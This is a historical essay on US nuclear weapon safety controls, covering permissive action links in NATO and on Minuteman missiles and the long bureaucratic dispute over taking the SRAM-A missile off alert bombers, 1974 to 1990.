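The services were less keen. Three committees under military officers or Defense Department officials studied the question in 1961 and early 1962, and some of the studies concluded that guards and procedures were enough. The Berlin crisis, meanwhile, made the question more urgent. Kennedy asked for urgent attention to stronger control over the weapons in NATO in a memorandum of August 31, 1961, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints an account of the declassified records. OpEdNews also reports that the joint committee wanted to know whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of the bombs on allied aircraft.

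According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". He and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until there were plans to put PALs on them. This gave everyone who wanted more nuclear weapons in Europe, including American commanders, a reason to accept the locks.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

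Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the options in a memorandum of May 29, 1962, which forms part of the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty:

- stop a single mentally disturbed person from using a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
- keep American or allied forces from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle
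- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

He thought existing measures already partly achieved the first aim. The last would need more research into weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. The locks available in 1962 therefore protected better against impulsive or disobedient custodians than against a government with a captured bomb and plenty of time.

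Wiesner's memorandum gave the cost and likely completion date of five programmes, each wider than the one before.

| Weapons covered | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| All weapons for allied forces, except British forces based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| The same, plus weapons for British forces based in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
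| The same, plus weapons for American forces in NATO, except those based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| The same, plus American forces based in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

On June 6, Kennedy chose the widest programme in National Security Action Memorandum 160. Locking only the weapons meant for allies would have cost $10.2 million, so more than half of the money went to weapons for American forces. Kennedy was therefore concerned about more than foreign pilots. Covering both groups may have made the locks less insulting to the allies. He told the Defense Department to consult the State Department about the political problems of having weapons assigned to each group.

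Installation began quickly. Stevens reports that kits for one type of missile reached the Air Force units guarding it about seven months after the Atomic Energy Commission provided the money. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the government's highest priority.

Full coverage took much longer. In July 1964, one month before the planned finish, the deputy secretary of defense wrote to Bundy about modified installation of PALs on various weapons, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*. Ten years later, during a confrontation between Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many shorter-range weapons in Europe still had no PALs. Fitting them took about two more years. In 1981, about half of the American weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, which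 stayed in use until 1987.

The original plan probably explains some of these gaps. For artillery shells and short-range missiles, Wiesner had proposed keeping the arming plugs in safes that would destroy their contents in an emergency. His plan included no hardware for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to use near the front line. These were among the first weapons an advancing enemy would have reached. The crash programme dealt with the bombs and longer-range missiles that could start a major war, and postponed work on the weapons that were hardest to lock.

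### The Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover missiles in the United States. The Minuteman, a long-range missile kept in underground silos, entered service in 1962, and the Air Force eventually had 1,000 of them. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on locks until officials had considered a feasibility report.

Accounts of what happened next are disputed. In January 2004, Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later a researcher on nuclear command, asked Robert McNamara what he had believed about the locks as defense secretary. According to Blair's column the following month, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), McNamara had thought that the missiles were locked. Blair told him that the locks were there but that every launch crew knew the combination, because the Strategic Air Command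 had quietly set them all to zeros. McNamara replied, "Who the hell authorized that?", as quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

The Air Force denied it in a document for Congress, which said that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. In his rebuttal, Blair (2015) quoted the Air Force's own records:

- The technical manual in force in June 1973 says that the code switches will "under normal conditions" be set at 00000000, and has a picture of the panel showing eight zeros. The launch checklist has no step for entering a different code.
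- The manual of March 1978 gives a different normal setting and adds a step in which the crew inserts an unlock code.
- The Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 says that it needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. From then on, the code would arrive with the launch order.

The last document is the most damaging to the Air Force, because a command can only remove a code from its launch centres if the code was there before. The denial may be literally true, since nobody has ever fired a Minuteman in war. But Blair's evidence indicates that crews could have launched without a code from outside until 1977, which the denial does not address. The zeros did not let one officer start a war alone, because crew members still had to turn their launch keys together and procedure called for a second launch centre to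 take part.

Blair's account of the motive is less secure. He wrote in 2004 that the command chose zeros to get round a safeguard, because it worried more about delays in wartime than about unauthorised launches. His later evidence allows a milder reading, in which the old panel was never a real lock and the first real lock came with the new panels of 1977. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) notes that an eight-digit code matches none of the usual descriptions of PAL types. The 1963 memorandum also shows that a lock for the Minuteman was still undecided. Either the command defeated a lock that McNamara had ordered, or McNamara was wrong about what the Air Force had installed. Either way, he believed in a safeguard that did not work, and nobody corrected him for about 40 years.

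According to Blair, the change in 1977 came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer launch officers. It had little to do with McNamara's worries. Each officer would have to go on duty more often, so the command decided to let one member of a two-person crew sleep during a shift. The new panels compensated for how this weakened the two-person rule, which requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls.

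### Bombers, submarines and British bombs

Bombers also had coded controls by about 1977. A coded switch on the aircraft, in addition to any lock inside the bomb, can keep the crew from releasing an armed weapon until authorisation arrives. This suits a bomber that takes off on warning and waits for orders, because the crew can prepare the weapon without being able to drop it.

Submarines were the last major American force to adopt coded controls. In 1990, a submarine's crew needed an order from outside to fire, but could physically launch the missiles without any outside information. The Navy relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of many of the crew. The Defense Department's 1994 review of nuclear policy called for coded controls on submarines by 1997, and the Navy appears to have met that date, about 35 years after Kennedy's order.

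The Navy had better reasons to delay coded locks than the Air Force. Foreign forces did not share custody of its submarines, and nobody was likely to capture one at sea. A submerged submarine is also hard to reach by radio, so its crew was more likely to be left without the code than a crew in a silo with cables to several headquarters. Requiring many people to cooperate in a launch protects well against one disturbed officer, but less well against a captain whose crew believes a false report that war has begun.

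Britain went without coded locks for even longer. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's WE.177 nuclear bombs had no coded lock, and that crews armed them with a cylindrical key like the key to a bicycle lock. The last of these bombs left service in 1998. *Newsnight* also cited archive papers from the 1960s in which the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, recommended PALs and the Royal Navy objected to the suggestion that its officers might disobey orders. The report shows that Britain considered locks and left them out, but it does not cover the guards and procedures around the bombs, so it does not show that a thief could easily have used one. Kennedy's order had covered American weapons assigned to British forces, so RAF crews could have worked with both locked American bombs and unlocked British ones.

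### Lost codes, broken links and distrust

Military officers had three main objections to PALs: the lock might fail, the code might not arrive, and the device implied that they could not be trusted.

Wiesner dismissed the first objection in 1962, writing that the equipment was simple and that people generally agreed it would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. But Stevens reports that the PAL batteries and their chargers developed reliability problems in Europe, and that Sandia had to send engineers to work through them with the troops. The officers' concern was reasonable, because a crew cannot use a weapon it cannot unlock, but better batteries and design changes could fix this kind of problem.

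The worry about missing codes was more serious. Let p be the probability that a launch order reaches the crew, and c the probability that the code arrives if the order does. Without a lock, the crew can carry out the order with probability p. With one, the probability falls to

p × c

If the code travels separately from the launch order, c could be well below one during a nuclear attack. Wiesner answered that any channel able to carry the order could also carry the code. The Minuteman system adopted in 1977 put the code inside the launch order, which brings c close to one. A crew that has received a complete order can then unlock its missiles, so the lock does little to reduce the chance that an ordered launch is carried out.

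This answer does not cover a crew that is supposed to fire when no order can reach it. If an attack destroyed the national leadership and every headquarters that held the codes, locked weapons would stay locked. Elliott points out the dilemma that codes held in one place could be lost in a single strike, but codes held further down the chain of command are more likely to leak. For example, if each headquarters with the codes had a 50% chance of surviving an attack and a 1% chance of leaking them, using five headquarters instead of one would raise the chance that the codes survive from 50% to 97%, but it would also raise the chance of a leak from 1% to nearly 5%.

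Governments using PALs could still choose where to strike this balance. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes, and that in an emergency the president could release them to the American custodian at each base, making the weapons as ready as they had been without locks. The objection was therefore a good argument about who should hold the codes and when to release them, but a weak one against having locks at all, because locks can be opened in advance but can't be installed at short notice.

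The third objection was about respect. During the 1961 studies, the services insisted on renaming the device from "prescribed action link" to "permissive action link", which sounded less like an instruction from civilians. Stevens recalls that many in the military thought the Atomic Energy Commission had forced the locks on them and that the locks interfered with their missions. Some still resented the locks decades later, and retired and serving officers confronted him about them in person.

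Although most officers deserved trust, the overall risk of misuse could still be substantial because an arsenal gives many people access to weapons. For illustration, if 10,000 people have enough access to misuse a weapon, and each has a one in a million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that somebody tries is about 1% a year. A lock guards against this risk without requiring a military service to decide which officers are unreliable, a judgment that any service would find difficult and unpleasant.

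The alternative was to rely on procedures, which have a mixed record. Blair writes that Minuteman crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in violation of the two-person rule, and that the Air Force knowingly ignored it. He was a persistent critic of the Air Force, but he had also worked in the launch centres. If he is right, the studies that concluded in 1961 that procedures were sufficient assumed a level of discipline that the Air Force did not maintain.

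### Why Europe got locks first

The danger was greater in Europe, which justified installing locks there first. A foreign government might have seized an American bomb from one of its own airfields, whereas nobody was likely to capture a silo in Montana. But this difference does not explain the 15-year gap between Kennedy's order and the new Minuteman panels, especially since his order also covered weapons that only American forces handled. An American crew could have launched a weapon without authorisation in either place, and a Minuteman could reach the Soviet Union within about half an hour.

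Political pressure explains more of the gap. In Europe, the joint committee had seen the problem firsthand and could ask whether the government was breaking the law. Kennedy then issued an order that named the weapons, required a schedule for his approval and came with a completion date. The Minuteman involved no allied pilots, raised no legal question about custody and was subject to no comparable order. The decision waited for a feasibility report, and most of the people who would have known that the missiles lacked a working lock belonged to the command that preferred not to have one.

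Money also mattered. A few years earlier, the military services had refused to pay for Sandia's safer aircraft control box. The $23.4 million for the locks came from a supplement to the Atomic Energy Commission's budget, so although the locks inconvenienced the services, they did not have to give up anything else they wanted to buy.

The services also gained from accepting the locks. In Europe, PALs ended the freeze on new deployments and let commanders spread weapons among more bases without losing control of them. In 1977, they let the Strategic Air Command run its missiles with fewer people. The Navy had no similar incentive to accept locks on its submarines during the Cold War, because they would not have given it more weapons or smaller crews.

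## How warnings about the SRAM-A missile went unanswered, 1974 to 1990

Kennedy got locks onto American weapons in Europe because he could give the armed services orders. Engineers worried about the SRAM-A, a short-range attack missile that Air Force bombers carried, spent more than 15 years trying to reach somebody with that power. Sandia's 1974 letter about unsafe weapons on aircraft had covered the missile, which had a W69 nuclear warhead. It stayed on alert bombers until June 1990, although by then the Defense and Energy Departments had told the president in writing that they were concerned about it.

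### Fire aboard a loaded bomber

In 1988 the Air Force kept nuclear weapons on bombers at 15 bases, according to *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1989), an annual report to the president by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy. The House Armed Services Committee panel worried that a bomber on quick reaction alert could catch fire during drills in which crews started the engines, or that another aircraft using the runway could crash into a loaded bomber parked nearby. The W69 had neither ENDS nor insensitive explosive, so a fire might set off its explosive and scatter plutonium, and engineers could not predict whether stray current would reach the detonators.

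On September 15, 1980, a B-52 on alert caught fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. It carried 12 nuclear weapons, including SRAM-As, and the wind blew the flames away from them. Roger Batzel, then the director of Livermore, told a closed Senate hearing in 1988 that the result could have been worse than the Chernobyl reactor disaster if the wind had blown the other way. That comparison looks too strong for plutonium contamination alone. The House panel estimated that each warhead that explodes would contaminate about 100 square kilometres, so 12 would have contaminated at most 1,200 square kilometres, less than half the area of Ukraine's exclusion zone around Chernobyl. The panel did not rule out a nuclear yield, which would have been far worse.

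Three days later, fuel began leaking from a Titan II missile in a silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 people, and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate. The accident involved a different weapon and a different kind of fuel, so it provides little evidence of how a W69 would behave in a burning bomber. But it did make it harder to argue that serious accidents had ended with airborne alert in 1968.

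Neither accident scattered plutonium. *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1988), the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy's report to the president for 1987, stated that no such release had happened since 1968. The weapons at Grand Forks had survived because of the wind, though an official could read the record as proof that the precautions worked. In the early 1980s the Air Force responded to the danger by improving firefighting at bomber bases and changing the engine-start drills. Stevens believes that Sandia's briefings contributed to these changes. They made a fire less likely to reach the missiles but did not make the missiles safer in a fire.

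### Letters to the Energy Department

Stevens, who took part in the dispute, gives the most detailed account of what happened next. After retiring from Sandia in 1985, he worked as a consultant to Peurifoy, who was by then a vice president. In June 1990 he wrote a paper supporting the case against the missile. He acknowledges that the events allow more than one interpretation and that he may not have the whole story.

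On February 26, 1988, Peurifoy wrote to Troy Wade, the acting head of the Energy Department's weapons programmes. He asked Wade to bring the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy and Defense departments, to Sandia for a briefing on the safety of older weapons. Wade did not reply. Less than three weeks later, Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, raised the matter with Joseph Salgado, the undersecretary of energy. Salgado agreed it was serious and said somebody should have briefed the secretaries of both departments. He then named Wade as the right person to deal with it.

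Wade did exchange letters about the missile that year with Robert Barker, the Defense Department's senior official for atomic weapons. Stevens calls the letters evasive but doesn't quote them, so readers cannot judge whether he is right. That same spring, Wade signed a policy declaring public health and safety "of paramount concern" in his department's weapons work.

Welber tried again shortly before he left Sandia at the end of March 1989. His staff had drafted a letter to the undersecretary, but Welber softened the wording and addressed it to Wade instead, because he wanted to keep good relations with the office that Sandia reported to. Nobody answered the letter. His concern was reasonable, since Wade oversaw all his other work, but Wade's office had already had the warning for a year, and another letter there was unlikely to get it to the secretary.

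Earlier that March, Peurifoy had asked Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had made its concerns clear enough to the government. Stevens took their inquiry to confirm that it had, sometimes by going outside normal channels. Despite these warnings, the missiles were still on the bombers.

### What the president's reports said

According to Stevens, when Sandia's staff tried in 1989 to get the SRAM-A into the annual report for 1988, they met "a wall of resistance" from junior military officers on Barker's and Wade's staffs. If so, the officers failed to keep it out, since the finished report called the missile's use on alert a safety concern shared by both departments. It also noted that this was the only weapon on alert bombers without improved parts to prevent an accidental nuclear detonation. The report for 1987 had already listed the SRAM-A as an alert weapon that lacked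 modern protection.

The White House therefore had the basic fact by the summer of 1988. But the reports presented it as a problem that the departments were already solving, and did not tell the president that he had a decision to make. The 1987 report described the start of engineering work on a replacement, the SRAM II, as a major step forward. The 1988 report said that the two departments had no significant disagreements about their safety judgments and responsibilities. It was 72 pages long and also covered fences, door locks and sonar for detecting enemy swimmers.

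Earlier efforts to replace the SRAM-A had failed. A timeline that Stevens reproduces includes a SRAM-B, which ended after the government cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977. Later studies of a new missile came to nothing, as did a study of a minimal upgrade to the W69. In the 1988 report, the departments planned to replace all the W69s between 1993 and 1998. By 1989, problems with the new missile and cuts in bomber funding had delayed the missile's warhead by a year. President Bush cancelled the missile, the SRAM II, in September 1991.

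The departments could move faster when the military wanted an old weapon back. In 1987 the Air Force returned the B53 bomb to active service for alert duty. The Energy Department began an accelerated retrofit that February and finished it 20 months later, in October 1988. The retrofit kits had only one strong link, and a missile warhead may be harder to modify than a large bomb. But if a similar partial fix had proved practical for the SRAM-A, it could have protected the missile for most of the 1980s.

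### How the warning reached the secretaries

In mid-1988 the Energy Department hired Gordon Moe, an executive at the defence contractor Pacific Sierra Research, to lead a review of how it managed weapons safety. The SRAM-A became the review's main example. Moe's panel concluded that "attention to safety has waned" and that the potential for an accident would remain unacceptably high until the departments resolved the issues. The panel was not fully independent of Sandia, because Moe had started his career there, Peurifoy was the panel's technical adviser and Stevens was one of its consultants. Moe briefed officials in both departments, with little effect.

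Luckily for the engineers, Senator John Glenn of Ohio came to New Mexico to campaign for a fellow senator, and the two spent half a day at Sandia on April 26, 1989. Glenn was interested in Peurifoy's briefing and asked whether the new energy secretary, Admiral James Watkins, had heard it. Watkins had not, and Glenn promised to raise it with him when they visited a nuclear plant together soon afterward.

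The Energy Department rehired Moe to brief Watkins and Cheney, the new defense secretary. Moe wanted Peurifoy to attend, but Peurifoy's superior refused to approve the travel money. Sandia's new president, Al Narath, wanted Peurifoy at a staff meeting that day. Narath had argued against Peurifoy's retrofit plan in 1974, but after some discussion he allowed Peurifoy to make the trip. The two secretaries received a briefing on July 13, 1989, almost 17 months after Peurifoy's letter to Wade.

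The missiles stayed on the bombers after the briefing, although officials took other steps. That autumn the Nuclear Weapons Council set up a safety committee, which commissioned a study of the SRAM-A. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved new handling procedures. Watkins insisted that the report to the president include the laboratories' concerns, and Bush heard about the problem in January 1990, according to a Washington Post story that the Roanoke Times (1990) reprinted.

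The Post's reporter R. Jeffrey Smith made the dispute public on May 23, 1990. That week the directors of all three weapons laboratories told senators that the missile should come off alert aircraft. The Los Angeles Times (1990) quoted one of them, Narath, as wanting "to see the exposure (of the bomber missiles) reduced". Senator James Exon, who chaired the subcommittee on strategic forces, called for a change "with all haste". The undersecretary of energy, John Tuck, agreed that the government was moving toward that change but wanted to wait for the safety study, due the following month.

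On June 8, sixteen days after the story appeared, Cheney ordered the Air Force to take the missiles off its bombers until the studies were complete, as the Roanoke Times' *Cheney Grounds Missiles Plutonium-Hazard Study Ordered* (1990) reported. The joint study found in July that the missile's safety was inadequate. In December Cheney permanently banned loading it on alert bombers in peacetime.

The timing suggests that publicity hurried the decision, but there were other pressures. The directors had given unanimous advice, a senior senator had endorsed it, and the study was almost finished. The Cold War was also ending, which made it easier to take some weapons off alert. Stevens dismisses the idea that the directors caused the change and says that the questions caught them unprepared. The Post's anonymous officials said that the directors had been concerned for more than a year. Both accounts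 may be right, since a director could share the concern without planning to raise it in public.

Cheney's order also left part of the problem unsolved, because it kept the missiles in reserve. The House Armed Services Committee panel objected that the Air Force would have to load them in a crisis, when crews would be under great stress.

### The case for keeping the missile on alert

The Air Force never publicly accepted that the missile was unsafe. In May 1990 its spokesman Dick Cole called the SRAM-A "a safe weapon system" and said the new handling procedures preserved its safety. An Air Force study in 1980 had disputed Sandia's claim that older weapons would behave unpredictably in an accident. Moe later recalled that the service's best arguments were that it had improved fire control since Grand Forks and that it had few unmodified weapons left, which it expected to retire soon.

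Barker's and Wade's departments, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, made a more careful case in *Nuclear Weapons Surety*, their report for 1989. They wrote that they wanted to remove the missile but had no replacement for it. They did not expect enough SRAM IIs until the late 1990s, even with priority funding. Meanwhile, Air Force restrictions were supposed to reduce the risk significantly.

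This position was reasonable if the bombers could not do their job without the missile. Deterrence has value, and John Nuckolls, Livermore's director, told reporters that the odds of an accident were much less than one in 100. But Cheney took the missiles off alert without a replacement, so by mid-1990, at least, they were less essential than the report implied. The departments' own schedule also kept some W69s in service until 1998, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation of early retirement. The Air Force's strongest argument was the restrictions, which could well have made a fire rare, but the Energy Department maintained that handling rules cannot fully make up for missing safety features inside a weapon.

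### Why the departments did not act sooner

The Energy and Defense Departments shared responsibility for the missile. The Energy Department could object to a weapon, but only the Defense Department could take it off an aircraft. When they disagreed, the Defense Department could usually outvote the Energy Department because it held two of the three seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, including the chair. Stevens says that members of the council's safety committee voted with their departments, and that the Defense Department could expect to win 6–2. He adds that Barker largely controlled the agendas. Dividing the work did have one advantage, since a single department might have had nobody whose job was to object. But no rule required unresolved objections to go to the secretaries.

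The service that used a weapon also chaired the groups that reviewed its safety. Most members of these groups usually reported to that service, according to the House Armed Services Committee panel. In the review of the SRAM-A, the Energy Department's representative recorded a minority opinion that the system did not meet the safety standards, but the missile stayed on the bombers.

Speaking up could damage a career. The law required the Energy Department official who chaired the council's safety committee to be a general or admiral on active duty. In 1990 he was a one-star rear admiral who might have to overrule two-star officers. Moe, a civilian, also seems to have suffered for his persistence. Stevens reports that Moe's persistence displeased military clients, on whom his firm depended. Moe left the firm to take a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and when he returned he was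 no longer a vice president.

Wade's post had no Senate-confirmed holder for more than three years before October 1990, which weakened the Energy Department's position on the council. The panel thought this clearly hampered the department. But it cannot fully explain why the warnings went unanswered, because Cheney removed the missile while the post still lacked a confirmed holder. Wade may also have disagreed with Sandia. Barker's office was handicapped because it reported to the defense secretary through three layers of management and was also responsible for chemical weapons and biological defense.

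Because the annual reports were classified, the dispute stayed among people who already had a position on it, and hardly anyone outside the two departments could ask why the missile was still on alert. Officials could have told the public much more than they did. The government had good reason to hide warhead designs and details of the alert force, but the House panel later explained the SRAM-A problem in an unclassified report without revealing a design.

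Barker's terms for the SRAM-A study required numerical estimates of the risk. The Energy Department had long argued that nobody could calculate such numbers for old weapons, because their parts behaved unpredictably when they burned. For example, if a fire had a 1% chance each year of reaching the missiles on a loaded bomber, the yearly risk of scattering plutonium would still depend on how the warhead responded.

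| Chance that the fire scatters plutonium | Yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 200 |

If engineers cannot say which row is right, their estimate of the yearly risk can be wrong by a factor of 500, however well they know the rate of fires. It was still legitimate for officials to ask for numbers, since they had to weigh the risk against a military benefit. Stevens himself had helped develop a probabilistic method in the 1970s for judging the safety of weapon transport, and the study that Barker demanded ended up supporting Sandia's side. But the study took time, and the missiles stayed on alert for most of it.

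Quick action was possible despite these obstacles. The same two departments rapidly corrected a serious safety problem in nuclear artillery shells, and the panel praised that correction as exemplary. The decision was probably easier because modifying the shells did not take any weapons off the alert bombers.

### Three reviews and their remedies

Outside reviewers tried three times between 1985 and 1990 to fix the process. The first review was by a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, with James Schlesinger as his deputy. The group judged the division of work between the departments sound, but found that nobody oversaw safety disputes well enough. Congress created the Nuclear Weapons Council at the group's suggestion. The council already existed when Peurifoy wrote to Wade in 1988 to try to get its attention, but it could do little about a problem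 if the official responsible for raising it did not do so.

Moe's panel therefore wanted an Energy Department official to chair the council whenever it discussed safety, and a separate committee to bring safety issues to the council. In December 1990, the House panel under Drell went further and proposed ways to bypass the officials in between.

Its "red teams" would look for dangers in each weapon's design and handling that others had missed. Los Alamos and Livermore would each lead the review of the other's designs, while Sandia would examine the complete weapon system. The Defense Nuclear Agency, a technical branch of the Defense Department, would examine how crews handled the weapon in service. Nobody could review a weapon they were helping to develop. A team that could not settle a disagreement with the designers could take it directly to the council and, if necessary, to both secretaries.

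The panel also proposed a small advisory committee, modelled on a British one, of experienced civilians and retired officers who would have no weapons programme to defend or promotion to risk. The committee would report directly to both secretaries and hear any substantial disagreement between the departments' red team members.

| Proposal | Review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Weapons Council | Clark, 1985 | Congress created it in 1986 |
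| Presidential directive on shared responsibility | Clark, 1985 | No direct action, but a 1988 directive reaffirmed the principle |
| Safety committee under the council | Moe, 1988 | Created in autumn 1989, merged into another committee in 1994 |
| Energy Department chairs the council on safety | Moe, 1988; Drell, 1990 | Not adopted by December 1990 |
| Joint red teams | Drell, 1990 | Unclear |
| Advisory committee to both secretaries | Drell, 1990 | Created in the early 1990s |
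| Joint policy statement on safety | Drell, 1990 | Cheney and Watkins signed one in 1991 |
| Burden of proof on showing that a weapon is safe | Drell, 1990 | Not in the 1991 statement |

The panel wanted those who deployed a weapon to bear the burden of proof, which could have made the most difference to the SRAM-A. Suppose that the government in the example above would tolerate a yearly risk of one in 10,000. The evidence is too uncertain for critics to prove that the risk is higher, or for the Air Force to prove that it is lower. The missile therefore stays on alert if the critics have to prove their case, and comes off alert if the Air Force has to.

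Taken literally, the rule would ban every nuclear weapon, because the panel said that nobody can confirm a risk of one in a million. The Energy Department already had a more practical test, which required engineers to demonstrate that a design would respond in a predictably safe way. In 1989 the department announced that, under this test, it could no longer verify that certain older weapons met the safety standards. Engineers can show that a strong link passes the test without calculating the odds of a crash.

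The Nuclear Weapons Council then approved a new procedure for such weapons, according to the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy. The services had to assess each weapon and explain their reasoning. If nobody could verify that a weapon met the standards or reasonably modify it to meet them, the two departments would evaluate the risk together, the military would state the benefit of keeping it, and the defense secretary would decide. The procedure was weaker than the rule the panel proposed a year later, because a doubtful weapon could stay deployed during the review, but it did require a named official to accept the risk.

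The joint policy that Cheney and Watkins signed in 1991 described safety, security, control and effectiveness as all "of paramount importance". It therefore gave no guidance for cases where they conflicted, and it did not settle who had to prove what.

The safety committee that came out of the July 1989 briefing lasted less than five years. Stevens found from its attendance lists that the departments sent increasingly junior people. In early 1994 the council considered merging it with another committee for efficiency. Richard Hahn, one of the safety committee's original members from the Energy Department, objected in writing that the merger would cripple its work on safety. The council merged the committees that summer.

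## How long the delays were and whether they were justified

The SRAM-A stayed on alert for more than 15 years after Sandia first warned about it. But in the late 1950s, the Air Force received a new safety device for its missile warheads 19 months after a review raised the problem. The table gives the dates for the main safeguards, followed by the changes that needed no new hardware or were made quickly.

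| Safeguard or change | Risk identified | Workable fix | First use | Full coverage | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDS | 1961 or 1968 (disputed) | 1969 or 1972 (disputed) | 1977 (1976 by one account) | After 1998 | The Defense Department preferred replacement to retrofits |
| Insensitive high explosive | 1958 | By 1979 | 1979 | Never | Loss of yield or range; late replacements |
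| Fire-resistant pits | 1958 | By 1990 | By 1990 | Never | Officials thought the gain too small for the cost |
| Coded locks in Europe | 1958 | 1960 | About 1962 | About 1976 | Planners left the hardest weapons until last |
| Coded launch control, Minuteman | 1958 | Unclear | 1977 (disputed) | 1977 (disputed) | No firm order; the Air Force worried about launch delays |
| Coded launch control, submarines | 1958 | Unclear | By 1997 | About 1997 | Fear of losing radio contact; trust in procedures |
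| SRAM-A off alert | 1974 | 1974 (no hardware needed) | June 1990 | June 1990 | Air Force opposition; the warning reached the defense secretary only in 1989 |
| Environmental sensing devices | January 1958 | 1958 | 1959 | About 1961 | Little delay |
| End of airborne alert | 1961 | 1961 (no hardware needed) | Cutback in 1966 | 1968 | The flights had military value until missiles took over |
| Artillery shell modification | Not public | Not public | About 1990 | Not public | Little delay |

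The design date for ENDS is disputed, and depends on whether one counts from the idea or from the tests that supported it. It is also uncertain when the delay ended. In 1995 the Los Alamos Study Group wrote that the last weapons without ENDS were already being retired, but three years later Plummer and Greenwood found weapons still in service without modern strong links. The Air Force has never accepted that Minuteman crews lacked a working code before 1977.

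Designing the safeguard was rarely the slowest step. Engineers had a coded switch two years after Iklé proposed locks, and ENDS four years after the 1968 safety standard. Insensitive explosive is the main exception. A joint Sandia and Los Alamos group recommended it for a proposed bomb in April 1972, according to Stevens, but the most promising formula was still at an early stage, and the first weapon to use it came seven years later. For the other hardware, most of the delay was between equipping the first weapon and equipping the last.

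### The changes that happened quickly

Environmental sensing devices are the motion sensors that the Army resisted for its Jupiter missile. In January 1958 the Air Force's safety study group reviewed a new warhead for long-range missiles. The group wanted to record that anyone who knew the circuits and had a handful of equipment could set the warhead off at full yield, so guards would have to be the main protection. Peurifoy, who supervised the warhead's electrical design, would not accept this. His team borrowed a motion-sensing switch from a bomb still in development and put two in the warhead. The Air Force had retrofit kits by August 1959. Sandia then ran a multimillion-dollar programme, lasting until 1961, to put similar devices in the warheads going to Europe.

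This fix was expensive and difficult. One of the switches contained a piston that had to be accurate to 20 millionths of an inch, and Stevens counts the invention of the clean room among the contributions to the effort. Sandia's own project groups resented the order to use the devices, which people had nicknamed "goofproofers", and Stevens heard that someone bluntly told a senior Sandia manager that the Air Force had no "goof off" personnel. But Sandia's executive vice president took a personal interest in the programme, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had given the missile warhead the highest national priority. Many of the weapons were also still in development or production, when changes are easiest.

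Airborne alert ended even faster. Weaver writes that the government cancelled the flights the day after the Thule crash. Cancelling them didn't require designing or installing anything. But the delay was seven years if counted from Goldsboro, which had already shown what could happen when an armed bomber broke up. Even after Palomares, the flights only became less frequent. Stevens gives rising cost as the supposed reason for that cutback, at a time when land-based and submarine missiles were taking over the most urgent targets. By 1968 the Air Force therefore needed the flights less than before.

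The nuclear artillery shells are the least documented case because the House Armed Services Committee panel's public report does not describe the defect or give the date of its discovery. The timing fits the arrival of three-dimensional computer models. If those models exposed the problem, the departments had a calculation from their own laboratories that was hard to dispute.

A clear defect, a cheap remedy, a recent accident and a person with authority could each plausibly speed up a decision. The SRAM-A is a useful comparison because some of these were present and the decision still took 16 years.

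| Change | Did the users accept the problem? | Cheap or procedural? | Recent accident? | Backing from someone with authority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sensing devices | The Air Force did, the Army did not | No | No | Yes |
| End of airborne alert | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artillery shells | Apparently | Not public | None known | Apparently |
| SRAM-A off alert | No | Yes | Yes, in 1980 | Only from 1989 |

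Taking the SRAM-A off alert required no new parts, and the fire at Grand Forks was a recent accident that could have prompted it. But the Air Force did not agree there was a problem, and no superior knew enough to overrule it. The sensing devices were not cheap, and no recent accident had prompted them, but they had support from the top of Sandia and from the Air Force's safety group. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that authority mattered more than cost.

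### The case for waiting

Officials who resisted changes could point out that there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Even the House Armed Services Committee panel, which wanted faster action, commended both departments on their safety record.

They could also point to deterrence. Suppose that a weapon on alert has a yearly chance h of a serious accident, which would do harm A, while a nuclear war would do harm W. Keeping the weapon on alert is worth the risk if it lowers the yearly chance of war by some amount d, such that

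d × W > h × A

If a war would do 1,000 times as much harm as the accident, and h is 1%, the weapon only has to lower the yearly chance of war by one in 100,000. Nobody could measure an effect that small, and a general in 1975 could sincerely believe that his bombers were having it.

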